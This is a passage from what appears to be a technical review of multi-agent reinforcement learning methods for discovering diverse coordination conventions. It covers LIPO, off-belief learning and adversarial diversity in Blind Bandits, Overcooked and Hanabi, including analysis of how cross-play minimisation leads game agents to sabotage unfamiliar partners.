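Charakorn and colleagues first tested LIPO on two versions each of a one-step matrix game and a rendezvous game, in which players steer points towards landmarks. In all four, LIPO found more solutions than the methods they compared it with. It was also better at finding solutions that work but score less than the best ones, like the 0.9 lever. In one version of the rendezvous game, a population of four found every landmark with or without the mutual-information term, but the term made the paths to the landmarks more varied.

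They then used a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Charakorn and colleagues list what each of the eight agents from a single run preferred to make:

| Preferred dish | Agents |
|---|---|
| Tomato and carrot salad | 2 |
| Chopped lettuce | 2 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 1 |
| Chopped onion | 1 |
| Chopped lettuce or chopped tomato | 1 |
| Any single-ingredient recipe | 1 |

The eight agents show six different preferences, some of which overlap. The two lettuce choppers may divide the work differently, or they may just have learned to obstruct each other, and their choice of recipe isn't enough to tell which. The matrix and rendezvous results are easier to interpret because a new choice or a new landmark is clearly a new solution.

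*n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) extends the method to larger teams by training the members of each team to be compatible with one another and incompatible with members of other teams.

### A game where it works

The small test game in which ADAP missed one of the two conventions is called Blind Bandits. It shows most clearly what cross-play minimisation adds. Two players each make *k* moves, left or right, and neither sees the other's moves. The team can score in two ways:

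- **Reward S:** the first player's first move is left and the second player's last move is left. The other moves do not matter.
- **Reward G:** the first player's first move is right, the second player's last move is right, and every other move is left.

Anything else scores 0. With three moves each, the players have 64 possible combinations, of which 16 earn S and one earns G. All the ways of earning S are compatible, because any first player who starts left scores with any second player who ends left. Pairing a player from an S team with one from a G team always scores 0, because either the first player starts left and the second ends right, or the first starts right and the second ends left.

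Ordinary self-play tends to find S. While the players still move at random, starting left earns S half the time, so it is worth S/2. Starting right earns G only if the five remaining moves are all correct, so it is worth G/32. Early training therefore favours left unless G is more than 16 times S.

In ten runs with three moves per player, Sarkar and colleagues found that two agents trained with ADAP's diversity penalty still almost always both settled on S. The agents can lower the penalty by varying the moves that do not matter, and S leaves four of the six moves free. A larger diversity weight led to G only sometimes and made training less stable. Sarkar and colleagues expect Trajectory Diversity to miss G as well, because only one trajectory leads there.

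Suppose that one agent has already learned S, and a second trains with its cross-play score subtracted at full weight. If the second agent also learns S, it earns S − S = 0. If it learns G, it earns G − 0 = G. The subtraction also changes the early stages of training. For a first player who is still choosing at random, starting left is worth S/2 in self-play, but it also earns S when paired with the trained agent's second player. That pairing is one of two mixed teams, so it adds S/2 to the average cross-play score, which cancels the gain. Starting right is still worth G/32 in self-play and adds nothing to cross-play, so training now favours right. The same calculation favours right for the second player's last move. In the experiments, the second agent consistently reached G.

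### How agents learn to sabotage

Blind Bandits is an unusually safe place to try this, because a player who cannot see its partner's moves cannot treat a stranger differently from a copy of itself. In most cooperative games it can, and then there is an easier way to lower cross-play than finding a new convention. The agent can check who its partner is and play badly with anyone else. Sarkar and colleagues call such a check a handshake, and illustrate it with two cooks in Overcooked:

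1. The first cook puts a plate down in an odd place.
2. If the second cook comes from the same training run, it picks up the plate. Otherwise it carries on fetching onions.
3. The first cook looks at the plate. If the plate has gone, both cooks get on with the meal. If it is still there, the first cook sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing until time runs out.

After the handshake, the cooks may work exactly as an older team does. To see why training prefers this to a new convention, suppose that an existing team delivers five dishes and λ_XP is 0.5. These invented scores compare three possible new teams:

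| New team | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks like the old team | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Divides the work in a new way | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooks like the old team, with a handshake | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

The handshake wastes a moment at the start, which reduces the team's output by 0.2 dishes, but it removes the whole cross-play penalty. The team with a new division of labour still delivers two dishes with old partners because its members keep trying to cook.

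The sabotage lowers the self-play score even less than the handshake does. A policy must specify an action for every situation, but self-play tests only the situations that two copies produce together. A plate is rarely left on the counter in self-play, because a copy picks it up. If a copy forgets the plate in one game out of 100 and giving up then loses all five dishes, the average self-play score falls by 0.05 dishes, while the cross-play penalty falls by up to 2.5.

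In situations that self-play never reaches, sabotage doesn't lower an agent's self-play score. Only the cross-play penalty depends on how the agent behaves there, and that penalty is smallest when the team scores as little as possible. Reducing λ_XP doesn't solve this, because any weight above zero still favours sabotage. A smaller weight only reduces how much self-play score an agent will give up for a handshake. Better optimisation wouldn't help either, because the optimal solution to this objective includes sabotage.

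Agents can tell very quickly whether they are playing with a stranger. If both players make an agreed gesture on their first move, each knows by the second move whether to cooperate. They may not need a special gesture, since a cook whose partners always bring onions from the right can recognise a stranger who brings them from the left. Two agents may therefore follow different conventions and also sabotage each other, in which case their cross-play score makes the conventions look less compatible than they are.

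By the derivation at the start of this section, adding a convention is guaranteed to improve the set only in proportion to *p*(πₙ), the chance of meeting a partner who follows it. For a saboteur, that chance is close to zero, because people do not abandon a kitchen when someone ignores a plate. The objective leaves out *p*(πₙ), so it gives the saboteur a higher score than the honest cook.

Cui and colleagues report the same outcome in Hanabi, where training for low scores in mixed teams produces policies that simply identify whether they are in self-play. Remedies such as mixed-play are meant to restore a penalty for sabotage. In mixed-play, agents must continue in self-play from situations that mixed teams have produced.

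### Can such agents still be useful?

Charakorn and colleagues had already identified part of the danger in their poster for a 2022 workshop version of the paper, where they warned that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act adversarially towards partners that behave differently. Such agents might be unsuitable for playing with people because they would not conform to what the user does. But they were meant as training partners, Charakorn and colleagues replied, and an adaptive agent trained with such partners was expected to learn to comply with whatever its current partner is doing.

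Some evidence supports this reply. In the 2023 paper, Charakorn and colleagues report that generalist agents trained with LIPO populations in multi-recipe Overcooked were more robust. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2024) qualifies this result. It finds that cross-play minimisation does produce diverse and specialised partners, but that these partners are overfit, meaning they often fail even with an ideal generalist. Removing the overfitting while keeping the specialised behaviour produced more robust generalists than the original partners did.

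The two-round version of the lever game suggests why. Copying the partner's first lever works only if the partner pulls it again. If the partner responds to a mismatch by pulling a random lever, copying works no better than guessing, so the agent has no reason to learn to copy.

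## How does adversarial diversity train a new convention in Hanabi?

Adversarial diversity (ADVERSITY), a method from Cui and colleagues, starts with one trained agent, the repulser. It then trains a new agent, the adversary, to play well with copies of itself using conventions that clash with the repulser's. The method rewards the adversary for failing with the repulser, but hides whether its current partner is the repulser or a copy of itself.

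Cui and colleagues set three requirements for the adversary. It must be nearly as skilful as the best known agents, because anyone who wants a weaker partner can take an earlier checkpoint. It must truly differ from the repulser, and a low cross-play score does not prove this, since brittle agents and saboteurs also score low. It must also be reasonable, a term they use informally. A reasonable agent does not sabotage, and its scores decline gradually as its partners become less like it. It also avoids symmetry breaking and other accidental codes, which even another run of the same method would be unlikely to reproduce.

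The ban on accidental codes still allows conventions, even though every convention has an alternative that would have worked. The repulser, rather than chance, is meant to determine which alternative the adversary adopts, so two training runs with the same repulser should produce similar adversaries.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for keeping accidental codes out of training, and ADVERSITY builds on it. In self-play, a chance habit becomes a code once the partner starts to treat it as evidence. Off-belief learning prevents this by having the agent interpret all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, while assuming that the policy it is learning, π₁, will make all future moves. At the first level, π₀ moves at random.

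Training takes these steps on every turn:

1. Two copies of π₁ are playing a real game. The player whose turn it is, player *i*, has seen the history τⁱₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ.
2. A belief model for π₀ samples a fictitious state, which is a possible state of the game that fits this history. In Hanabi, this means a new hand for player *i* that fits the hints.
3. A simulator applies *a*ₜ to the fictitious state and returns a reward, *r*′ₜ.
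4. The partner sees the fictitious state from its own side of the table and makes its move, which earns *r*′ₜ₊₁.
5. Training uses these two rewards and ignores those of the real game, which then continues with *a*ₜ.

The learning target for *a*ₜ is

δ_OBL = *r*′ₜ + γ *r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ² *V*(τ′ⁱₜ₊₂)

where *V* is the estimated value of the rest of the game from player *i*'s next turn. The self-play target has the same form but uses the real rewards and the real next history.

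### Why an arbitrary signal earns nothing

In the earlier example of action X, a card was playable 40% of the time overall but 50% of the time after X, which was enough for a self-play partner to start responding to X. In off-belief learning, the partner gets a new hand on each of its turns, drawn as if a random player had chosen the earlier actions. A random player is equally likely to choose X whatever the partner's hand, so the card is playable in 40% of the new hands whether or not X came before. The partner has no reason to respond to X, so the sender gains nothing by choosing X when the card is playable.

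The literal information in a hint still holds after the new deal. In the earlier example, the red stack is at 2 and Ben knows only that one of his cards is red, so that card is playable in 25% of the sampled hands. If Anna then points out his 3s and this card is among them, it is a red 3 in every sampled hand. Playing it always earns a point, so Ben learns to play it and Anna learns to give the second hint. Hu and colleagues call play "grounded" if it relies only on such verifiable information.

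One test of the idea used a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can also decline to guess and earn 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code. When agents from different pairs are teamed up, about half the teams share a code and score 10, and the others score −10. In off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice used the light at random, so a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 and he takes the 0.5 instead. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, compared with 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. All ten independently trained agents learned to remove the barrier, and they scored 5 both with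 themselves and with each other.

Two simpler methods do not achieve this. An agent that learns a best response to a random partner ends the game at once, because the partner would waste the information. Off-belief learning therefore assumes random play only in the past. Giving a self-play agent the grounded probabilities as an extra input is not enough either. Hu and colleagues note that such agents would still develop codes, and the input would lose its meaning.

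### How repeated levels build skill

For each starting policy π₀, off-belief learning has exactly one correct result. Hu and colleagues prove this for policies of the form

π₁(*a* | τⁱ) ∝ exp(*Q*(τⁱ, *a*) / *T*)

Here *Q* is the expected value of an action under the fixed belief. The temperature *T* is above zero and makes the policy choose equally good actions equally often. On the last move of a game, *Q* depends only on the belief. On the move before, it depends on the belief and on the policy already computed for the last move, and so on back to the start. *Q* never depends on how π₁ behaved earlier, so early accidents cannot reinforce themselves.

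A neural network only approximates this result. In the cat-and-dog game, higher levels began to differ between runs because rare situations gave noisy estimates and each level amplified the noise. It is also unknown whether separately written versions of the method would agree, since Wolski and colleagues tested this only for Other-Play.

A grounded agent cannot infer anything from its partner's choice of one hint over another, which limits its score. Hu and colleagues therefore train a new belief model on games played by level 1, use it to interpret past moves at level 2, and repeat the process for higher levels. They prove that each new level's self-play score is at most *t*_max *T*/*e* points lower than that of the level below, where *t*_max is the maximum number of moves. For a game of 80 moves and *T* = 0.01, this bound is 0.29 points.

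Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how the released agents' play changes from level to level. The table combines the failure rates from their paper with Hu and colleagues' scores. The predicted failure rate is based only on the literal hints and the visible cards.

| Level | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Predicted failure rate of plays | Actual failure rate |
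|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% |

Agents trained at higher levels of off-belief learning make plays that look riskier but fail less often, so they must be getting information from their partners' choices. Agents from separate training runs still interpret those choices the same way. By contrast, Other-Play agents with the same network design scored 24.14 in self-play but only 21.77 in cross-play. When paired with an agent trained to imitate human players, off-belief learning agents averaged 13.56 at level 1 and 16.76 at level 4, while Other-Play agents averaged 8.55.

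Even level 1 is not perfectly literal. Fukushima and colleagues point out that a hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand, and even a randomly chosen hint reveals slightly more than its literal meaning. In their simulations with random hints, the actual failure rate differed from the prediction by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and Puphal trace most of the change between levels to one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. Plays made right after a colour hint on the same card rise from 18% of all plays at level 1 to 40% at level 5. At level 5, 41% of these plays would be expected to fail based on the literal information in the hints alone, but fewer than 1% do.

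The same agents rarely use a convention that experienced human players teach each other, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that beliefs built from a fixed base policy may be unable to express such a hint. ADVERSITY builds its beliefs the same way, so its adversaries may also miss such conventions.

### The repulsive step

ADVERSITY adds one random choice to each turn of off-belief learning. With probability λ, it takes a repulsive training step, in which it uses the repulser's belief model to interpret the past, has the repulser make the partner's move, and reverses the sign of the rewards. Otherwise, it takes an ordinary off-belief step, with a copy of the adversary as the partner.

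Let πℓ be the adversary at level ℓ, *B*ℓ₋₁ the belief model for the level below, μ the repulser and *B*_μ the repulser's belief model. At level 1, the belief model below is the one for random play. Training then runs as follows:

1. Deal a real game, with πℓ playing both hands.
2. On each turn, give the active player's history τⁱₜ to πℓ, which chooses an action *a*ₜ.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below λ, select *B*_μ as the belief model and μ as the partner, and set *w* = −1. If not, select *B*ℓ₋₁ and πℓ, and set *w* = 1.
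4. Sample a fictitious state from the selected belief model.
5. Apply *a*ₜ to the fictitious state and record the reward *r*′ₜ.
6. Show the result to the selected partner, apply the move it chooses and record the reward *r*′ₜ₊₁.
7. Store the history, the action and the target *Q*ₜ = *w* *r*′ₜ + *w* γ *r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ² *V*_diff(τ′ⁱₜ₊₂).
8. Apply *a*ₜ to the real game and go on to the next turn.
9. When the game ends, add it to a store of recent games. Draw a game from the store and adjust the network to reduce the squared error between its estimates and the targets.

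Cui and colleagues present the algorithm with Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action. In their experiments, they instead trained with PPO, using the same fictitious targets, because it was faster and needed less memory.

Averaged over the random choice in step 3, the target gives the difference value of an action:

*Q*_diff(τⁱₜ, *a*ₜ) = (1 − λ) E[ *r*′ₜ + γ *r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ² *V*_diff(τ′ⁱₜ₊₂) ] + λ E[ −*r*′ₜ − γ *r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ² *V*_diff(τ′ⁱₜ₊₂) ]

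The first average is over hands from *B*ℓ₋₁ and moves by πℓ, and the second is over hands from *B*_μ and moves by μ. *V*_diff is the average of *Q*_diff over the actions that πℓ might choose:

*V*_diff(τⁱₜ) = Σₐ πℓ(*a* | τⁱₜ) *Q*_diff(τⁱₜ, *a*)

*V*_diff keeps its sign even in a repulsive step because it already accounts for later repulsion. It is calculated as if, on each of the player's future turns, the repulser will step in for one move with probability λ. An action that spoils the rest of the game therefore lowers the target, whichever partner the algorithm has drawn.

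All this switching happens in fictitious states, because letting the repulser take over at random moments in the real game would change which situations the adversary learns from. Cui and colleagues use the repulser's belief model as well as its moves so that the repulser is less likely to face situations unlike those in its own training.

### Why the adversary cannot tell who its partner is

The adversary chooses its action in step 2, before the algorithm draws the partner in step 3. The draw does not depend on the history the adversary has seen, which comes from a game with a copy of itself, so the probability that the repulser will answer the next move is always λ.

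The simpler method that Cui and colleagues use as a baseline also has λ = 0.25, but it keeps the same partner for a whole game, so the history gives the partner away. Suppose that copies of the new agent make a certain opening move in 99% of games and the repulser never does. If the move does not appear, the probability that the partner is the repulser rises from 25% to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 97%

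Suppose the team has 10 points and one life left, and the agent knows from the hints that one of its cards is unplayable. Playing it would forfeit all 10 points. The reward's sign is reversed when the agent plays with the repulser, so the baseline agent expects 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 10, or about +9.4, for sabotaging the game. The adversary in ADVERSITY expects 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, and it also loses whatever it could have scored later. Both belief models sample only hands consistent with the hints, so the card is unplayable in every sampled hand.

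An action that loses *c* points with either partner has an expected reward of −(1 − 2λ)*c*, which is negative when λ is below one half. To gain from repulsion, the adversary needs an action that works with its copy and fails with the repulser, as a new convention does. It is disputed whether hiding the partner's identity prevents every kind of sabotage.

The repulser never makes a move in the real game, so the adversary does not train on the histories the two would produce together. The adversary therefore has no incentive to sabotage in those situations, unlike an agent trained by plain cross-play minimisation, but it also gets no practice in playing them well.

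### An example with two hints

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the repulser reads a rank hint as "play" but ignores colour hints. The adversary sees a playable card in its partner's hand and can hint at its rank or its colour. For simplicity, ignore discounting, the cost of the hint and the rest of the game, and assume that a copy of the adversary would play the card after either hint.

- **Rank hint.** The copy plays the card and earns 1 point, with probability 0.75. The repulser also plays it, with probability 0.25, but this point counts as −1. The hint is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.
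- **Colour hint.** The copy again earns 1 point with probability 0.75. The repulser doesn't play the card, so nothing is subtracted. The hint is worth 0.75.

Training therefore favours the colour hint. Repulsion also changes how the adversary responds to hints. Suppose the adversary's partner has just hinted at the rank of one of its cards. The card has a 40% chance of being playable under *B*ℓ₋₁, but a 95% chance under *B*_μ, because the repulser would hint at a rank mainly to say "play". Counting only the immediate point, playing the card is worth 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.06.

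After a colour hint, *B*ℓ₋₁ might again give 40% but *B*_μ only 10%, because the repulser would have used a rank hint for a playable card. Playing is now worth 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.28, so the adversary becomes less willing to play after rank hints than after colour hints. Once it stops playing after rank hints altogether, a rank hint earns nothing with a copy and still loses a quarter of a point on average with the repulser. The value of a rank hint falls from 0.5 to −0.25, while a colour hint is still worth 0.75.

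Fukushima and Puphal found that plain off-belief learning also moves towards colour hints, so here repulsion pushes the adversary in a direction it would probably have taken anyway. A repulser that reads colour hints as "play" is a harder test, because repulsion then works against that tendency.

### Seven levels

The adversary's first level interprets its copies' past moves literally, so its skill is limited for the same reason as in plain off-belief learning. Cui and colleagues train seven levels, each with a belief model for the one below. They start with λ = 0.25 and reduce it by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero. The table shows what this does to the two hints if the copy would still play after either one:

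| Level | λ | Value of a rank hint (1 − 2λ) | Value of a colour hint (1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5–7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The advantage of the colour hint equals λ, so it disappears at level 5, where training becomes plain off-belief learning. A rank hint would then work just as well if the partner understood it, but the partner does not. Level 5 interprets hints with a belief model trained on level 4's games, in which players point out playable cards by colour. In those games, a card might be playable 95% of the time after a colour hint and 20% of the time after a rank hint. Level 5 therefore learns to play after colour hints and wait after rank hints, so the sender still earns a point only by hinting at the colour. Level 6 learns the convention from level 5, and level 7 from level 6.

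Lower values of λ help at later levels because repulsion can make the adversary play worse. At level 1, a quarter of the training steps reward the adversary for lowering the score, so it may give up a useful move only because the repulser would also understand it. By level 5, it can concentrate on playing well within the convention it already has.

The code is not guaranteed to survive levels 5 to 7. The uniqueness proof shows that each level 4 policy leads to a single result at those levels, but two different level 4 policies could still lead to the same convention. If level 6 could score more by moving back towards the repulser's code, no penalty would prevent it. The evidence that final adversaries remain incompatible with their repulsers comes from Cui and colleagues' experiments in Hanabi.

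Each level needs both a policy and a belief model. Cui and colleagues trained levels 1 to 4 together and then the last three, because they could not run all seven at once. Every 50 training steps, each policy received the latest belief model from the level below. Training one policy took three million steps, with 6,400 games running in parallel. They name the amount of computing required as the method's main limitation, since a varied partner pool would require a whole hierarchy for every new adversary.

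### What the game must allow

ADVERSITY needs a game in which players take turns, everyone sees every action, a simulator is available and some information is hidden.

The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. If both diners choose a restaurant at the same moment, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play, which can settle on either restaurant. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in order, with the first move hidden until both have chosen. Each run then gives the same result, but that result may not be useful. In the dinner game, B assumes that A chose at random, so each restaurant has an expected value of ½ to B, who also chooses at random. They then meet half the time, whatever A chooses.

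The reinterpretation step depends on actions being public. A belief model estimates the hidden cards by relating each past move to the policy that supposedly made it. If some moves were secret, the model would have to reconstruct them too. The partner must also see the active player's action to respond to it in the fictitious state.

The algorithm needs a simulator for the fictitious moves, because it has to set up a game with the sampled hand and play two moves without changing the real game. The network's memory must also work for both the real and the fictitious game, so Cui and colleagues use a design in which the memory stores only public information. In Hanabi, the public history stays the same when a player's hand is swapped for another.

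Because Hanabi hides information, one game history fits many possible hands, which the belief models can resample. The repulser's belief model can sample hands that make the past moves look more like the repulser's own. But it cannot change the moves themselves, and the adversary learns to make moves that the repulser would not. The belief model may therefore have to sample hands for games unlike any it was trained on.

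Plain off-belief learning has the same weakness, because each belief model learns from one level's games but is then used on the next level's. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues measured the effect in a two-life version of Hanabi. When the belief model had one attempt to produce a hand, the hand was consistent with the public information on only about 83% of turns. Training the model partly on the next level's games raised this to more than 99.5%.

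ADVERSITY samples ten hands and uses the first one that fits every hint, and it has to discard fewer than 1% of training steps. But a hand can fit every hint and still be very unlikely given the repulser's past moves. A repulsive step that uses such a hand penalises the adversary for agreeing with a convention that the repulser does not have.

If nothing is hidden, the belief model has only one state to sample, so it cannot reinterpret anything. Sarkar and colleagues add that cross-play in their games can produce observations that never occur in self-play, and conclude that belief reinterpretation would not help there. For example, when a plate is still on the counter, both cooks can see it, and no hidden information could make it look as if one cook had been playing with a copy of itself.

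## What conventions did adversarial diversity find in Hanabi?

Cui and colleagues trained three adversaries against each of four repulsers. All twelve adversaries scored about 24 with copies of themselves, and eleven scored less than half that with their repulser. The conventions were less novel than one would expect from those scores, because the adversaries that agreed best across training runs had moved to a convention that two of the other repulsers already understood.

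### The repulsers and the baseline

Cui and colleagues chose four repulsers, each with a different origin:

- **Rank Bot**, an Other-Play agent that prefers rank hints, scores 24.14 in self-play.
- **Color Bot** prefers colour hints because its training reward favoured them. It scores 24.32.
- **Clone Bot** learned to imitate people from records of human games and scores 20.77.
- **The off-belief agent** comes from level 5 of off-belief learning and scores 24.35.

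Some of these agents were already incompatible. Rank Bot and Color Bot average only 4.77 points together, while Color Bot and the off-belief agent average 22.52.

The baseline, self-play worst response, is a simplified version of LIPO. Its agents have the same network design as the adversaries. In a quarter of their training games, they play with the repulser and all rewards are reversed. They can learn to recognise the repulser because partners never change during a game.

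The table gives averages over three training runs. "Between runs" is the intra-algorithm cross-play score, measured by pairing agents trained separately against the same repulser.

| Repulser | Adversary: self-play | Adversary: with repulser | Adversary: between runs | Baseline: self-play | Baseline: with repulser | Baseline: between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
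| Color Bot | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 |
| Off-belief agent | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 |

The baseline is the better method if we consider only high self-play and low cross-play. It loses at most 0.4 points in self-play and scores almost zero with any repulser. The case for ADVERSITY therefore depends on why its agents fail with their repulsers and whether separate runs arrive at the same convention.

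The adversaries to Rank Bot arrived at the same convention in different training runs, since they scored almost as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the repulser, not chance, determines which convention the agents learn. The contrast with the baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that sabotages unfamiliar partners will also sabotage an agent from another run of its own method.

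A high entropy bonus can also produce agreement between runs without off-belief learning. In the two-player results of *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the bonus raised the average score between separate runs of plain PPO from 15.63 to 24.43. It might also make the baseline's runs more alike, though it would not remove the baseline's incentive to sabotage.

### Sabotage

To measure sabotage, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card even though the information it had showed that the card was unplayable. For example, a card that a hint has identified as a 1 is unplayable once all five stacks have been started. The table shows the average number of such plays per game when each agent played with the repulser it had trained against.

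| Repulser | Adversary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.06 | 2.36 |
| Color Bot | 0.10 | 1.14 |
| Clone Bot | 0.05 | 2.17 |
| Off-belief agent | 0.09 | 2.04 |

Each of these plays loses one of the team's three lives, so most baseline agents nearly ended the game by themselves. The adversaries made such a play in at most about one game in ten. Off-belief agents make 0.057 such plays per game even in self-play, so the adversaries' rate is close to that of ordinary mistakes and gambles.

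The baseline agents also sabotaged games with the three repulsers they had not trained against, an average of 1.57 times per game. But they did not ruin every game with an unfamiliar partner. In the paper's main comparison of eight agents, the baseline agents trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot both averaged about 10 points with Rank Bot and about 9 with each other. Perhaps these partners sometimes behaved enough like a copy of the agent to pass the check.

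The baseline's figure is lower with Color Bot because the count is strict and a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. A red card, for example, could still be the next one the red stack needs. Cui and colleagues found that this baseline agent instead played cards it had received no hints about, which is very poor play but doesn't count as sabotage.

A finer measure would use the exact failure probabilities that Fukushima and colleagues calculate. In their example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The next playable cards are the red 2 and the blue 4, and the play fails with probability 5/8. The strict count ignores this play because the card might have worked. Good agents also make plays that look risky when they rely on a convention, so it would be most informative to compare an agent's plays with copies of itself to its plays with unfamiliar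 partners.

Cui and colleagues also counted how many of the team's lives each player lost. The baseline agents were responsible for 2.67 of the three lives lost per game, and the adversaries for 1.42. Two honest players who misread each other equally often would be expected to lose 1.5 each.

Neither measure detects sabotage through hints, because both attribute a misplay to the player who plays the card. ADVERSITY leaves some incentive for this sabotage. Suppose the team has 10 points and one life left, and the adversary can give a hint that would lead the repulser to play an unplayable card. At level 1, the repulser makes the next move in a quarter of the training steps, so the hint earns the adversary 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points on average. If a copy of the adversary would ignore the hint, the adversary loses little more than a hint token by giving it. An adversary that learned such hints would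 lose few lives itself and never knowingly play an unplayable card.

### What the adversaries do differently

To see what the agents had learned, Cui and colleagues made a table for each one showing the probability of every move given the partner's previous move. There are 20 possible moves, so each table has 400 entries. A table would show, for example, that an agent often plays its second card after one kind of hint but not after another.

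All the adversaries to Rank Bot used colour hints to point out playable cards, as one would expect from penalising a convention based on ranks. The colour convention is also easy to state in words, which Cui and colleagues consider desirable in itself.

The off-belief agent tends to respond to a discard with another discard. Its adversaries learned a less obvious convention, in which a player discards their last card to signal that the partner should play. The rules don't connect this discard to the partner's hand, so the signal works only between players who share the convention.

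The repulsive training step is a plausible explanation. The off-belief agent understands both literal hints and the use of colour to mark playable cards, so the points it scores from such hints count against the adversary. If the adversary discards, the off-belief agent discards too and scores nothing. Repulsion therefore penalizes signalling with discards less than signalling with hints. A discard also returns a hint token, so signalling this way need not be wasteful, and these adversaries still averaged 24.11 in self-play.

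The tables of moves show only single moves and the replies to them, averaged over all stages of the game, and a striking entry may account for little of the score. Fukushima and Puphal tested how much particular conventions matter to plain off-belief agents by forbidding plays in the situations where the agents relied on them. Blocking one such situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the agents conveyed the same meaning in other ways. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, although the losses from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. The same experiment on an adversary could show how much it depends on colour hints or on discarding its last card.

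### Did the adversary to Rank Bot discover anything?

Judging by the cross-play scores, the adversary to Rank Bot is close to two existing agents. Its row in this table is an average over the three runs.

| | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot | With off-belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color Bot | 4.77 | 24.32 | 14.09 | 22.52 |
| Off-belief agent | 12.21 | 22.52 | 15.90 | 24.35 |
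| Adversary to Rank Bot | 1.94 | 19.98 | 10.09 | 20.21 |

The adversary scores about 20 with both Color Bot and the off-belief agent, and it uses colour hints, the trait Color Bot is named for. Anyone who wanted a partner that clashes with Rank Bot could have used Color Bot instead.

However, this result is encouraging as a test of the method. The adversary never trained with Color Bot and was not rewarded for hinting at colours. Rank Bot was the only agent it was trained to differ from, yet all three runs reached a convention that other agents can use. The adversary scored 20 with two agents it had never trained with, which a saboteur would not have done.

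Repulsion seems to have removed most of the compatibility with Rank Bot that remained after plain off-belief learning, while leaving the adversary able to play with the off-belief agent. Plain off-belief learning already moves towards colour hints, so the off-belief agent is a rough baseline for training without repulsion. It scores 12.21 with Rank Bot, compared with 1.94 for the adversary. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary trained for seven levels and the off-belief agent for five.

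Sarkar and colleagues derived a bound in which how much a new agent adds to a partner pool depends on the difference between its self-play score and its best score with an existing member. If the pool is the four repulsers, that difference is only about 4 points for the adversaries to Rank Bot, so in this sense they rediscovered a known convention, with variations.

Adversaries to Color Bot, by contrast, averaged between 3 and 9 points with Rank Bot, so pushing them away from colour hints did not lead them to Rank Bot's convention. None of them scored above 12 with any of the four repulsers.

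### Differences between runs

Scores differ widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. The next table lists individual results from an appendix to the paper, which gives the score of every pair. The runs are in the same order throughout, and the middle column gives scores for the first run paired with the second, the first with the third, and the second with the third.

| Repulser | With repulser, by run | Between runs | Best score with any of the four repulsers, by run |
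|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.18, 1.56, 2.07 | 24.04, 24.22, 23.99 | 20.39, 20.41, 20.17 |
| Color Bot | 3.53, 4.28, 1.12 | 8.67, 21.15, 2.97 | 9.17, 11.57, 3.47 |
| Clone Bot | 4.88, 10.62, 6.94 | 20.28, 22.24, 21.61 | 8.98, 16.45, 14.50 |
| Off-belief agent | 1.67, 20.00, 5.53 | 2.17, 8.86, 13.96 | 2.23, 20.00, 5.53 |

One of the three adversaries to the off-belief agent scored 20.00 with it, so that run failed at its main task of scoring low with that agent. The three runs averaged 9.07, which is not representative of any of them. The main comparison of eight agents includes only the run that scored 1.67, so it does not show the failure.

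This adversary may have drifted back towards its repulser in the last levels of training, when repulsion is switched off, or it may never have moved away. We can't tell which from the published scores, because they are all for the top level.

For Color Bot, the average of 10.93 between runs is just as misleading, because the first and third runs scored 21.15 together and so largely agreed, while the second found a different convention. Runs agreed least for the two repulsers that use colour hints to mark playable cards. In those cases repulsion opposes the tendency of off-belief learning, and several alternative conventions may be about equally good.

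Three runs per repulser are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and one unusual run affects two of the three pairings. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in the card game Yokai tend to cluster around several values, so they trained eight runs of each implementation. In one implementation, three of the eight were noticeably weaker than the rest.

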